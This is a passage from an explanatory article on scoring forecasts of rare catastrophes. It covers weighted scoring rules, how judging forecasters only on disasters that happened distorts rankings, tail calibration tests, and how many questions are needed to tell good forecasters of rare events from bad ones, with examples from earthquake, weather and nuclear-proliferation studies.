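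Merkle and Steyvers also compared 624 people with the average forecast of the crowd. By Brier score, the average beat 519 of them, an example of the "wisdom of crowds". Under a rule with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which emphasises low probabilities, it beat only 333, just over half. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it sometimes gave a low probability to a change that then happened, and the second rule penalises that heavily. A crowd's good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that its average can be trusted on rare events.

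They recommend first choosing the ratio α/(α + β) to reflect the relative cost of false alarms and missed events. When that ratio was between 0.2 and 0.8, the remaining choice of parameters had little effect on their results, but it mattered more at more extreme ratios. Thresholds for catastrophes are far below 0.2, so an organiser scoring catastrophe forecasts can't assume that all reasonable rules will give the same ranking.

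### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a weight function for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They wanted to compare methods for estimating how often a language model produces a particular rare output. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss uses the weight

w(t) = (t + ε)^(−α).

Here α sets how steeply the weight w(t) rises as t approaches zero, and ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the weight finite. (This α is not the α of the beta family.) If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is the integral of |p − t| w(t) between p and q, as before.

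The shift ε caps the weight at ε^(−α), so an estimate of zero gets a large but finite loss. With a floor on the log score, forecasters can sometimes improve their expected score by reporting zero. The shift doesn't create this incentive, because the weight is still positive everywhere, which makes the rule strictly proper.

Without the shift, α = 0 gives half the squared error and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss:

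p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a tenfold error gets the same penalty whether the event has a chance of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton used it in earlier work on the same problem. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which they avoided by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know those probabilities in real use.

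Parulekar and Liu prove that underestimating by a given factor is penalized more than overestimating by that factor when α is above 1.5, and less when α is below 1.5. A calculation from their formulas, with ε set to zero, shows how quickly this difference changes with α. The units differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| α | Loss if the estimate is ten times too high | Loss if it is ten times too low | Equivalent rule |
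|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 0.4 | Squared error |
| 1 | 6.7 | 1.4 | Log score, for small probabilities |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 | Itakura–Saito |
| 3 | 0.4 | 40.5 | |

An estimate ten times too high puts the risk on the wrong side of a much wider range of thresholds than one ten times too low. To offset this, an organiser who fears an understated catastrophe more than a false alarm needs a weight that rises more steeply than the log score's as the threshold approaches zero. Parulekar and Liu suggest values of α from 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks.

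They tested estimation methods on three small language models, and the results show how much α can matter. An existing method called QLD usually gave estimates that were too high. Their own method, GA-AMLS, breaks a very rare event into a chain of more likely steps and multiplies the probabilities. Its estimates were closer to the truth on the whole, but some were far too low. With α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had a lower average loss than QLD on the smallest model (17 against 67) and on the largest, and the two were nearly tied on the middle one. With α = 2, QLD had the lower average loss on all three models, including 8 against 670 on the smallest. The estimates were the same in both comparisons, but the higher α penalized underestimates more heavily, which favored QLD because it usually overestimated.

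The "true" probabilities in this test were themselves estimates, from about 4.3 billion random inputs for each type of text. A 1-in-a-billion event would turn up only about four times, so its estimated probability would have an error of around 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable cases, GA-AMLS no longer led consistently at α = 1.5.

### When only the outcome is known

The Shifted-Power Bregman loss was built to compare estimates with known probabilities. Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, and tournament organizers can observe only whether one happened.

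Integrating the Itakura–Saito weight for a yes-or-no outcome gives a forecast of q a loss of 1/q + ln q − 1 if the event happens and ln q if it does not. An honest report still has the best expected score, but ln q falls without limit as q approaches zero, so a forecaster can earn unlimited credit for a tiny probability whenever nothing happens. Buja and colleagues show that a rule avoids this only if its weight near zero rises more slowly than 1/t².

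Suppose the true probability is 1 in 10,000 on each of 1,000 unrelated questions. One forecaster gives that probability, and another gives 1 in 100,000. A judge who knew the true probability would penalize the second forecaster by 6.7 per question and the first by nothing. A judge who sees only outcomes would put the second forecaster ahead by 2.3 on every question where nothing happens, and behind by about 90,000 on any question where a disaster occurs. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 disasters occurs, in which case the worse forecaster wins easily.

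A positive ε makes both the credit and the penalty finite, but it doesn't supply the missing information. Parulekar and Liu also multiply each loss by a power of the true probability, so that rarer events still count in the average. For yes-or-no questions, an organiser would have to replace the true probability with something else, such as a base rate fixed in advance. Using the forecaster's own probability would create a new incentive to misreport.

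A scoring rule can still penalise tenfold overestimates and underestimates equally using only outcomes. Buja and colleagues derived a suitable rule from boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many simple models. Its loss is √((1 − q)/q) if the event happens and √(q/(1 − q)) if it does not, and its weight near zero rises like t^(−1.5). A forecast of 1 in 10,000 loses 100 if the disaster happens and 0.01 if it does not. One disaster therefore adds as much loss as 10,000 questions without one, and a forecaster's ranking could depend entirely on whether one occurred.

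### Does a weight function bring values into scoring?

One might object that a score should measure only accuracy. If an organiser adds weight at a probability of 1 in 10,000 because a certain safeguard seems worth buying, the score is no longer neutral, because it also reflects a judgement about costs.

Every proper scoring rule already has a weight function over decision thresholds. The Brier score gives a threshold of 50% the same weight as one of 1 in 10,000. There may be good reasons for that choice, but it isn't neutral. The same problem arises in medicine with the AUC, a popular measure of how well a test separates sick patients from healthy ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts that David Hand showed that, for a calibrated test, the AUC averages over a particular and undesirable mix of costs.

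The choice of weights also doesn't change what an honest forecaster should say, but it does affect how imperfect forecasters rank. Waghmare and Ziegel argue that ranking them requires choosing a rule that suits the application. The weights can also affect an AI model trained on the score, since a model that can't be accurate everywhere will tend to be most accurate where the weight is greatest.

The objection applies more strongly to the person who picks the weights. Merkle and Steyvers point out that proper rules constrain forecasters much more than they constrain whoever chooses the rule. An organiser who already knew the forecasts and outcomes could look for a weight function that ranked a favoured group first. Publishing the weights before the tournament would prevent that.

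People who disagree about how much to spend on preventing human extinction have different thresholds for acting, so no single weight function suits them all. Merkle and Steyvers suggest plotting forecasters' scores under many rules, which would let readers see whether one forecaster does better at all the thresholds they care about or only at some.

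## What goes wrong when forecasters are judged only on the disasters that happened?

All the scoring rules discussed so far count every forecast, including forecasts of disasters that never came. The public tends to judge forecasters differently. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the economists who had predicted it won fame for their foresight. After an earthquake killed 309 people at L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in a case about their failure to warn the public. (Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.)

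*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) warns that if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". The dilemma is that skilled forecasters who honestly give rare disasters a low probability will look foolish whenever one happens. The paper also cites a 2005 study by Philip Tetlock, in which experts who got more media attention tended to be less accurate.

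### Scoring only the disasters

Suppose two forecasters each make 1,000 forecasts about disasters that have a 1% chance of happening, and ten of the disasters occur. One always says 1% and the other always says 90%.

| Forecast | Average Brier score, all 1,000 cases | Average Brier score, the ten disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
| Always 90% | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The alarmist loses badly overall but wins easily among the disasters.

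If only disasters are scored, a forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q has an expected Brier score of p(1 − q)², because the "no disaster" term is dropped. This is lowest, and therefore best, at q = 1 whatever p is. Someone who believes 1% and someone who believes 50% both get their best expected score by reporting 100%, so the rule is no longer proper.

Counting disasters more heavily, without ignoring the other cases, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If each disaster counts w times as much as each non-event, the best report under any strictly proper rule becomes

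wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With w = 100, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting about 50%. Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan showed in 2011 that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper, a general result that Lerch and colleagues also give. Weight functions for yes-or-no events avoid this problem because they apply to decision thresholds, which don't depend on the outcome.

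Judges can safely select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. They could collect every forecast that gave a disaster more than a 10% chance, and count how many of those disasters happened. The sample would then include false alarms as well as successes.

Lerch and colleagues also simulated the dilemma for forecasts of a quantity. They drew 10,000 outcomes, each from a bell curve with its own centre. The perfect forecaster knew each centre, the unconditional forecaster knew only the long-run average, and the extremist knew each centre but always added 2.5 to it.

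| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scored best on the largest outcomes despite a very large, deliberate bias. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes much more predictable, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the largest outcomes. The distortion is therefore worst for events that nobody can predict well, which probably include most catastrophes.

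### From whether to how bad

A yes-or-no question also leaves out the size of a disaster. If the question is whether a storm will do more than $500 million of damage, a $1 billion storm and a $100 billion storm both count as "yes". A forecaster can convey more by giving a probability distribution over possible amounts of damage.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades such a distribution. It treats every possible amount x as the threshold of a yes-or-no question, takes the Brier score for each question, and adds them up:

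CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is x or less, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the rule is proper.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives a storm a 50% chance of doing no damage, a 30% chance of doing $1 billion in damage and a 20% chance of doing $3 billion. The storm does $1 billion. For each threshold between zero and $1 billion, the forecaster gave a 50% chance that damage would exceed it, and it did, so the Brier score is 0.25. For each threshold between $1 billion and $3 billion, the forecaster gave a 20% chance that damage would exceed it, and it did not, so the score is 0.04. The first range is $1 billion wide and the second $2 billion, so the CRPS is (1 × 0.25) + (2 × 0.04) = 0.33.

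The threshold-weighted CRPS emphasises extremes by multiplying the Brier score at each threshold by a weight fixed in advance. If only thresholds over $1 billion count, the forecast above scores 0.08. Someone who had been certain of $3 billion in damage would score 2, so false alarms are still penalised. The score is proper because the weights don't depend on what happens and every case is scored. In the simulation, the extremist came last again under this score, with 0.575 against 0.018 for the perfect forecaster.

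Lerch and colleagues then compared four statistical models of US inflation and economic growth, using quarterly data from 1985 to 2011. Two models used only the past values of the series they forecast, while the other two also used other economic data. One of each pair let its parameters and volatility change over time. These are the scores for inflation, one quarter ahead:

| Model | CRPS, all quarters | CRPS, only high-inflation quarters | CRPS weighted towards high inflation |
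|---|---|---|---|
| One series, fixed | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| One series, changing | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |
| Several series, fixed | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.026 |
| Several series, changing | 0.162 | 0.302 | 0.022 |

The best model overall fell to third place when only high-inflation quarters counted, but it ranked first again under the threshold-weighted score. On those quarters alone, all four models seemed better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than inflation in the current quarter, which makes little sense. Only about a tenth of the quarters, roughly ten, qualified as extreme, so the exact scores for them are not very reliable.

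The same reversal has confused the debate about AI weather forecasts. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with a leading physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do best when only records that occurred were scored, while the AI models generally did better under weighted scores that also counted false alarms. The AI models predicted records too rarely and mostly erred by missing them, while the physics-based model predicted them more often and mostly erred through false alarms.

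The weighted scores were not entirely neutral either. One of them, a weighted squared error, penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are on opposite sides of the threshold and equally far from it. Biegert and colleagues add that this score arguably favours AI models trained to minimise squared error.

Threshold weighting also fails when the threshold is higher than anything observed. The score then depends only on how much probability each forecaster put above the threshold, and the forecaster who put the least there gets the best score. Lerch and colleagues saw this in a simulation with 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which probability falls slowly as outcomes get larger. As they raised the threshold, statistical tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS increasingly favored a forecast whose tail was too light.

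### Heavy tails that barely change the score

With unlimited data, a strictly proper scoring rule would rank the true distribution first, but a forecast with a very different tail can score almost as well.

*Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) proves this for the CRPS and its weighted forms. It also gives a formula for the expected CRPS when both the forecast and the truth are heavy-tailed. In one example calculated from that formula, two forecasters both have an expected score of about 0.68, compared with 0.58 for a perfect forecast, although one puts the 1-in-1,000 loss at twice its true size and the other at two-fifths of it. Such a tie doesn't by itself show that the CRPS is flawed, since any score will penalize some overstatements and understatements equally.

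The more serious problem is that a forecaster can get the tail badly wrong and lose almost nothing in expected score. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, show this for every proper scoring rule, as long as the expected scores are finite. They mix a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution, F, into the true distribution, G. However small λ is, the heavier tail eventually dominates the probabilities of the largest outcomes.

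The proof needs only properness. Let L be the expected loss from reporting G when F is true. Now imagine that the mixture is true. A proper rule must then give the mixture at least as good an expected score as G. Outcomes come from G with probability 1 − λ and from F with probability λ. Whatever the mixture loses to G in the first case, it has to win back in the second, where it can gain at most L. The expected loss from reporting the mixture when G is true is therefore at most

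λL / (1 − λ),

which shrinks to zero as λ does. The same reasoning covers the more dangerous mistake of leaving out a heavy tail that really exists. If the mixture is true, the expected loss from reporting G is at most λL.

For example, suppose a forecaster thinks annual losses follow an exponential distribution with an average of $1 billion. This is right except that each year there is a 0.1% chance that the loss comes from a heavy-tailed distribution with the same average, under which the chance of exceeding x billion is 1/(1 + x)². The true chance of a loss above $20 billion is then 2.3 in a million, about 1,100 times the forecaster's estimate of 2 in a billion. The forecaster's expected CRPS is about 0.5, and missing the heavy tail adds only 0.00000003 to it.

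The result applies only to properties of the extreme tail, such as the tail index, which describes how slowly the probability falls as outcomes grow. The chance of a loss above $20 billion can be scored as an ordinary yes-or-no forecast, and an organiser can put extra weight on small probabilities. Brehmer and Strokorb note that high quantiles, such as the 1-in-1,000 loss, are also easier to score than the tail index. But a forecast can have a good average score and still be wrong about the tail. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats this warning for AI models that forecast whole distributions.

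Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, offer a partial solution, which they apply to car insurance claims. They score only the largest observations, after dividing each by a high threshold that rises as more data arrive. If the data are heavy-tailed, these ratios approach a distribution that depends only on the tail index, so a strictly proper scoring rule can distinguish one index from another. They also rescale the forecasts to cover only outcomes above the threshold, so forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating the chance of disaster. However, the method doesn't test forecasts of how often disasters happen, and it needs many large observations.

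### Checking the tail directly

In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove that combining several scoring rules does not solve the problem either. They propose checking the tail's calibration instead, with two tests above a high threshold.

The first test, of occurrence, compares the number of times the threshold was exceeded with the sum of the probabilities the forecaster gave to exceeding it. If the probabilities add up to 4 but the threshold was exceeded 10 times, the ratio is 2.5 and the forecaster understated the risk.

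The second test checks whether forecasts get severity right. Suppose a forecast implies that if rainfall exceeds 15 mm, it has an even chance of also exceeding 20 mm. Over many forecasts, when rainfall exceeds 15 mm, it should exceed the level given an even chance about half the time, a level given a 10% chance about 10% of the time, and so on for other percentages. If it exceeds these levels much more often, the forecast tails are too light.

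A forecast is tail calibrated if it passes both tests in the limit as the threshold rises. The severity test uses only the extreme cases, but the occurrence test uses every case, so a forecaster who always predicts disaster will fail it.

Allen and colleagues tried this on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts from 112 European weather stations. They corrected the raw forecasts with two statistical methods, one based on a logistic distribution and the other on a distribution designed for extremes. The logistic method's CRPS was about 1% better, so a forecaster relying on the CRPS would have chosen it. But its tails were clearly too light, while the other method's tails were close to calibrated. At 15 mm of rain, the logistic forecasts failed the tests for both severity and occurrence by a wide margin. The other method's forecasts passed the severity test and narrowly failed the occurrence test.

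Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration doesn't measure how informative a forecast is. The tests also need data, so they would be of little use for a catastrophe that has never happened. In the rainfall study, a threshold of 15 mm left roughly 400 cases. Developers can still use tail calibration in training. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) proposes adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to the scoring rule.

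### Taleb's objection and Tetlock's reply

The risk analyst and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb thinks in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) that yes-or-no accuracy is the wrong goal for most real risks. In his example, a trader expects the market to rise but bets on a fall. This is consistent, because a fall is less likely but could be very large. Counting correct predictions would be a poor way to judge whether such a trader makes money.

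The gap between a disaster's probability and its expected harm depends on how heavy the distribution's tail is. In a bell curve, outcomes beyond the 1-in-1,000 threshold average less than 10% above it. In the heavy-tailed distribution behind the "80/20 rule", in which 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, outcomes beyond the threshold average more than seven times its size, however high the threshold is. Taleb concludes that there is no "typical" disaster under heavy tails, so a forecast that a "collapse" will or won't happen is not a useful measure of risk.

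Probability and harm can even move in opposite directions. Under Taleb's formulas for a lognormal distribution with a fixed average, increasing the spread parameter from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of an above-average outcome from 31% to 16% but raises those outcomes' contribution to the average from 69% to 84%.

This objection is weaker for the largest catastrophes, because the number of deaths can't exceed the number of people alive. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 800 million deaths, for example, is already about a tenth of the world's population. With the institute's expert estimate of a 2% chance of such an AI catastrophe by 2050, the expected number of deaths from one is between 16 million and 160 million. A few more yes-or-no questions with higher thresholds would narrow this wide range.

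In 2022 Taleb and several co-authors went further, calling research on superforecasters a "masquerade" that passed off sports-like tournaments as a way to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were meant to help US intelligence analysts answer questions that would resolve soon, never to assess extreme risks. The organisers deliberately chose events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening.

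Tetlock and colleagues argue that accuracy and caution are complementary. Forecasters tell real threats from false ones, and policymakers decide how many false alarms they will accept. In an illustration loosely based on tournament data, policymakers who want to catch half of all real threats must accept false alarms in 16% of harmless cases with superforecasters, but 31% with ordinary forecasters. Someone who fears catastrophe can lower the threshold for raising an alarm, and better forecasters will still reduce the number of false alarms.

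They also argue that precaution requires probabilities. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto technologies from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, and rejecting those claims requires some judgement of how likely they are.

That is a good answer to the claim that probability forecasts are useless, but it doesn't show that superforecasters are good at judging rare catastrophes. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer. When they wrote, nobody had tested whether their ways of selecting and training forecasters worked for extreme risks. They also agree that such risks need different measures, including full probability distributions and scoring rules such as the log score.

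## How many forecasts does it take to tell a good forecaster of rare events from a bad one?

To tell whether someone is good at judging extreme risks, we have to compare many of their forecasts with what happened. *The forecasting proficiency test* suggests that about 100 everyday questions are enough to tell skill from luck. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a Metaculus simulation, suggests that 100 is often too few. One simulated forecaster knew the true probabilities, which were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the others made random errors. With 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, a standard statistical test found a significant difference less than half the time.

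Small gaps between forecasters take far more predictions to detect than large ones. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, estimates that an 80% chance of detecting small differences between AI models and market prices requires 2,200 to 15,500 predictions. For rare events, the number needed is much higher.

### When nothing happens, the lowest forecast wins

If none of the events in a tournament occurs, the forecaster who gave the lowest probabilities ranks first under every strictly proper scoring rule, whatever the true probabilities were. This is because a forecast then loses points only for the safeguards it would have led people to buy needlessly, and a lower forecast justifies fewer safeguards.

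If 100 independent questions each have a true probability of 1%, the chance that none of the events happens is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. When none happens, a forecaster who always says 0.1% beats one who always gives the correct 1%, and one who always says 0% beats them both. If even one event happens, the 1% forecaster beats the other two under both the Brier and log scores.

A significance test may not reveal the mistake. If none of the events happens, the 0.1% forecaster leads the 1% forecaster by the same amount on all 100 questions. The usual tests compare the average lead with how much it varies from question to question. Here it doesn't vary, so a meaningless lead would look like overwhelming evidence.

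Coelho (2026) proves a similar result in *Comparing tail forecasts* for forecasts of extreme quantities, such as the loss that a bank should exceed on only 2.5% of days. Until an outcome falls beyond one of the forecasts, the less cautious forecaster holds a small, steady lead, which is often statistically significant under a popular test even if that forecaster is worse. Coelho compared six models on seven stock indices, in windows of 250 days. When the test significantly favoured the less cautious model, the ranking on the remaining days was the opposite in 18.4% of cases, compared with 6.9% when it significantly favoured the more cautious model.

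### How many questions are enough?

Suppose the true probability is 1% on every question, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 0.1%. Under the log score, the first forecaster gains ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.303 on the second whenever an event occurs, and loses 0.00905 whenever it does not. The average gain per question is

0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.01407.

The two possible results are 2.312 apart, so the standard deviation of the gain is

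√(0.01 × 0.99) × 2.312 = 0.2300.

This is 16 times the average gain, so luck dominates any short contest. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average gain is 0.2300/√n. For the expected lead to equal two standard errors, n must be

(2 × 0.2300 / 0.01407)² ≈ 1,070.

Under the Brier score, the average gain is 0.000081 and its standard deviation is 0.00179, which gives about 1,960 questions.

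With enough questions for the better forecaster's expected lead to be two standard errors, that forecaster gets the better score about 98% of the time but has only about an even chance of a statistically significant lead. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly twice as many questions, about 2,100 under the log score and 3,800 under the Brier score.

The same calculation for other probabilities shows how quickly the numbers grow:

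| True probability (and the better forecast) | Worse forecast | Questions needed, log score | Questions needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 100 | 180 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,070 | 1,960 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 10,800 | 19,700 |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 108,000 | 198,000 |

In almost every row, the questions would produce about 11 events on average under the log score and 20 under the Brier score. Telling the forecasters apart depends on the number of events, and rarer events take more questions to produce. Coelho proves the equivalent for forecasts of extreme quantities. The 2025 statistics paper *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* found the same pattern in simulated tests of whether two variables are related. Adding events made the tests better at finding a real relationship, but adding cases without an event did not.

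Smaller disagreements take even more questions to settle. If the true probability is 1% and the worse forecaster says 0.5% instead of 0.1%, it takes about 5,100 questions to tell the two forecasters apart with the log score. The Forecasting Research Institute's two estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 are 0.47% and 0.3%. If the higher one were right, it would take about 22,000 independent questions of that kind to tell them apart.

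When each forecaster repeats a single probability on every question, their ranking depends only on how many events occur. A forecaster who always says 1% gets a better log score than one who always says 0.1% if events occur on more than 0.39% of questions, and a better Brier score if they occur on more than 0.55%. The log score is therefore more likely to rank the 1% forecaster first when 1% is right, but the Brier score is more likely to rank the 0.1% forecaster first when 0.1% is right. A specially designed scoring rule would only move the cut-off. Lerch and colleagues likewise found that weighting a proper rule towards extremes generally adds little statistical power.

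### Correlated questions

These numbers apply only if the questions are independent. Suppose they come in groups of ten, such as questions about ten banks in the same country, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The standard correction multiplies the number of questions needed by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. Telling the forecasters apart then takes about 3,000 questions with the log score, instead of 1,070, and about 5,500 with the Brier score, instead of 1,960.

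A risk that affects every question does more damage. If every pair of outcomes has correlation r, then n questions provide only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This can never exceed 1/r, however many questions the organiser adds. For events with a 1% chance, a correlation of 0.01 means that if one event occurs, the chance of any other rises from 1% to 2%. That is a weak link, yet it limits even a million questions to the value of 100 independent ones, less than a tenth of what the log score needs. Questions about AI disasters could easily be linked this strongly, because one technical breakthrough or one failure of regulation could affect many of them.

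### The earthquake test

Earthquake forecasters can be scored on thousands of questions. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project, divides regions into small cells and compares the forecasts for each cell with the earthquakes that follow. Serafini and colleagues calculated how often such a comparison could identify the better forecast.

In a hypothetical example, each cell had a 0.1% chance of an earthquake. One forecaster gave that probability, and another gave a third of it. Each possible number of earthquakes produced a confidence interval for the difference between the forecasters' expected scores. The result counted as a preference if the whole interval favoured one forecaster, and as no preference if the interval included zero.

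With 10,000 cells and an average of ten earthquakes, these were the chances of each result when the 0.1% forecast was right:

| Score | Prefers the correct forecast | Prefers the forecast that is too low | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 21% | 0.05% | 79% |
| Log score | 30% | 0.05% | 70% |
| Gambling score, against a reference forecast of 0.5% | Less than 0.01% | 33% | 67% |

Comparisons using the Brier and log scores rarely favoured the wrong forecaster, but most were inconclusive. The log score did better because it needed 12 earthquakes to favour the correct forecast, and the Brier score needed 13. If the lower forecast was right instead, both scores identified it only 15% of the time. By the two-standard-error calculation, separating these forecasts when 0.1% is right would take about 26,000 cells with the log score and 36,000 with the Brier score.

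Serafini and colleagues call the chance of reaching either verdict the "probability of expressing a preference". They calculated it for 2,000 to 20,000 cells and found that it generally rises with the number of cells and with the gap between the forecasts. They point out that organisers can do this calculation before any earthquakes happen, to check whether an experiment could distinguish the forecasts. Real earthquakes cluster in space and time, so 10,000 real cells provide less information than 10,000 independent ones.

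The gambling score did worse because it is biased. Seismologists designed it to compare several forecasts without a reference model, and some experiments used it to rank them. Each forecaster bets one unit on every cell, divided between "earthquake" and "no earthquake" according to their probabilities. Whoever bet on the actual outcome shares the pot, in proportion to their bets. If a forecaster says p, the average forecast is m and the true probability is t, the forecaster's expected winnings are

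(p − m)(t − m) / (m(1 − m)).

When the average forecast is too high, t − m is negative, so everyone below the average has positive expected winnings. Suppose the true probability is 0.1% and three forecasters say 0%, 0.1% and 0.5%, for an average of 0.2%. The forecaster who says 0% has twice the expected winnings of the one who is exactly right. If the average is too low, the score rewards exaggerating the probability.

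Serafini and colleagues prove that the gambling score is proper only when two forecasters compete directly, and that it then ranks them the same way on average as the Brier score. With three or more, adding a bad forecast can change which of the others ranks higher. Comparing each model separately with a reference forecast, as some researchers have done, is also biased. In the last row of the table, where the reference was five times too high, the score almost never preferred the correct forecast.

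Newer tools use proper scores. *The EEPAS Model Revisited* (2025) describes the testing software pyCSEP, whose scores include the Brier score and a log-likelihood score. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) recommends looking at many scores together and singles out the Poisson score, a version of the log score for earthquake counts, as especially suitable when probabilities are low.

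### A 25-year wait

Human forecasters have rarely faced a test of this kind over decades. One exception, from Philip Tetlock's research on expert political judgement, is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). It scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997, the last of which became resolvable in 2022.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 potential nuclear powers, mostly countries, would declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with a test explosion. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible secessions and border changes. Every question covered periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers classed 15 participants as specialists in nuclear proliferation and nine as specialists in borders, based on how they described their work.

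The researchers deliberately chose changes that were uncommon but not extremely rare. The table shows how often they happened and the average Brier scores. The "base rate" forecaster assigns each event a probability equal to how often such events turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Question | Base rate | Always 0% | Always the base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
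|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists did clearly better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Over 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to the others, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists gave a nuclear forecast above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On the nuclear questions with the shortest time horizons, where almost none of the events happened, always forecasting 0%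 did as well as the specialists.

This is evidence that some people can forecast decades ahead, but it comes from very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and Pakistan and North Korea count twice because both groups forecast them. The main significance test treated 126 combinations of country, starting year and period as separate results. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues report that someone who acted whenever a specialist gave a five-year probability of at least 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with false alarms in 4% of other cases. But Pakistan's 1998 tests were the only event that happened within five years, so the 82% corresponds to nine of the eleven specialists who gave a forecast for Pakistan in 1997.

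We can also learn little about small probabilities from this study. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and were told to answer zero if the probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero, and someone who thought the probability was 4% gave the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a million. To calculate log scores, the researchers had to replace each zero with 1%. They acknowledge these problems, and also that the samples were small and that participants rushed, answering for about one country a minute.

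In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists gave an average of 5% over ten years, and the others gave 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better, with an average Brier score of 0.01 over the 10-year and 25-year questions, against 0.06 for the others. A single use before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists 0.85 and the others 0.73.

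Tetlock and colleagues call this a "cautionary tale" and recommend the log score, but its harsher penalty can't show who was right when no war happens. They note that the true risk of nuclear war from 1997 to 2022 might have been 5% a year, or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of no nuclear war in those 25 years would have been 28%.

### Pooling smaller disasters

One remedy is to score forecasters on many less severe rare events, such as bank failures, industrial accidents and disease outbreaks. If each event had a true probability of 1%, a tournament with 200 unrelated questions a year would take a little over five years to ask the 1,070 needed with the log score. At 0.1%, asking enough questions would take 54 years. At 10%, it would take only about six months, but the questions would test judgement of much larger probabilities.

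Organisers can also look for early warning signs of the catastrophe itself. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) imagine a war between great powers in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people. Existing tournaments could track short-term events that might lead to such a war. Karger and his colleagues think longer-term debates will require a new kind of tournament that still holds forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy.

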